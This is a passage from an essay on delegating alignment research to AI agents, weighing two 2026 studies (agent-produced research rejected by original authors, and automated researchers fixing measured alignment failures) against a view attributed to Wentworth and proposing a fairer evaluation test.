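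Two findings from 2026 are relevant to the dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had fixed measurable alignment failures.

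The second result fits what both sides expect, because a good measurement plays the same role as the Moon landing. But the result doesn't show whether the measurement captures what people care about, and neither did the success of the weak-to-strong agents described earlier.

The first result mainly shows that the agents' research was not good enough, so it supports Wentworth less than it appears to. The evaluation worked, since the authors recognised the problem. They had already worked on the same questions, and Wentworth expects delegation to succeed in that case. A more direct test would show the same two results to capable researchers who had never worked on those questions, with and without an AI critic, and count how many accepted the work.
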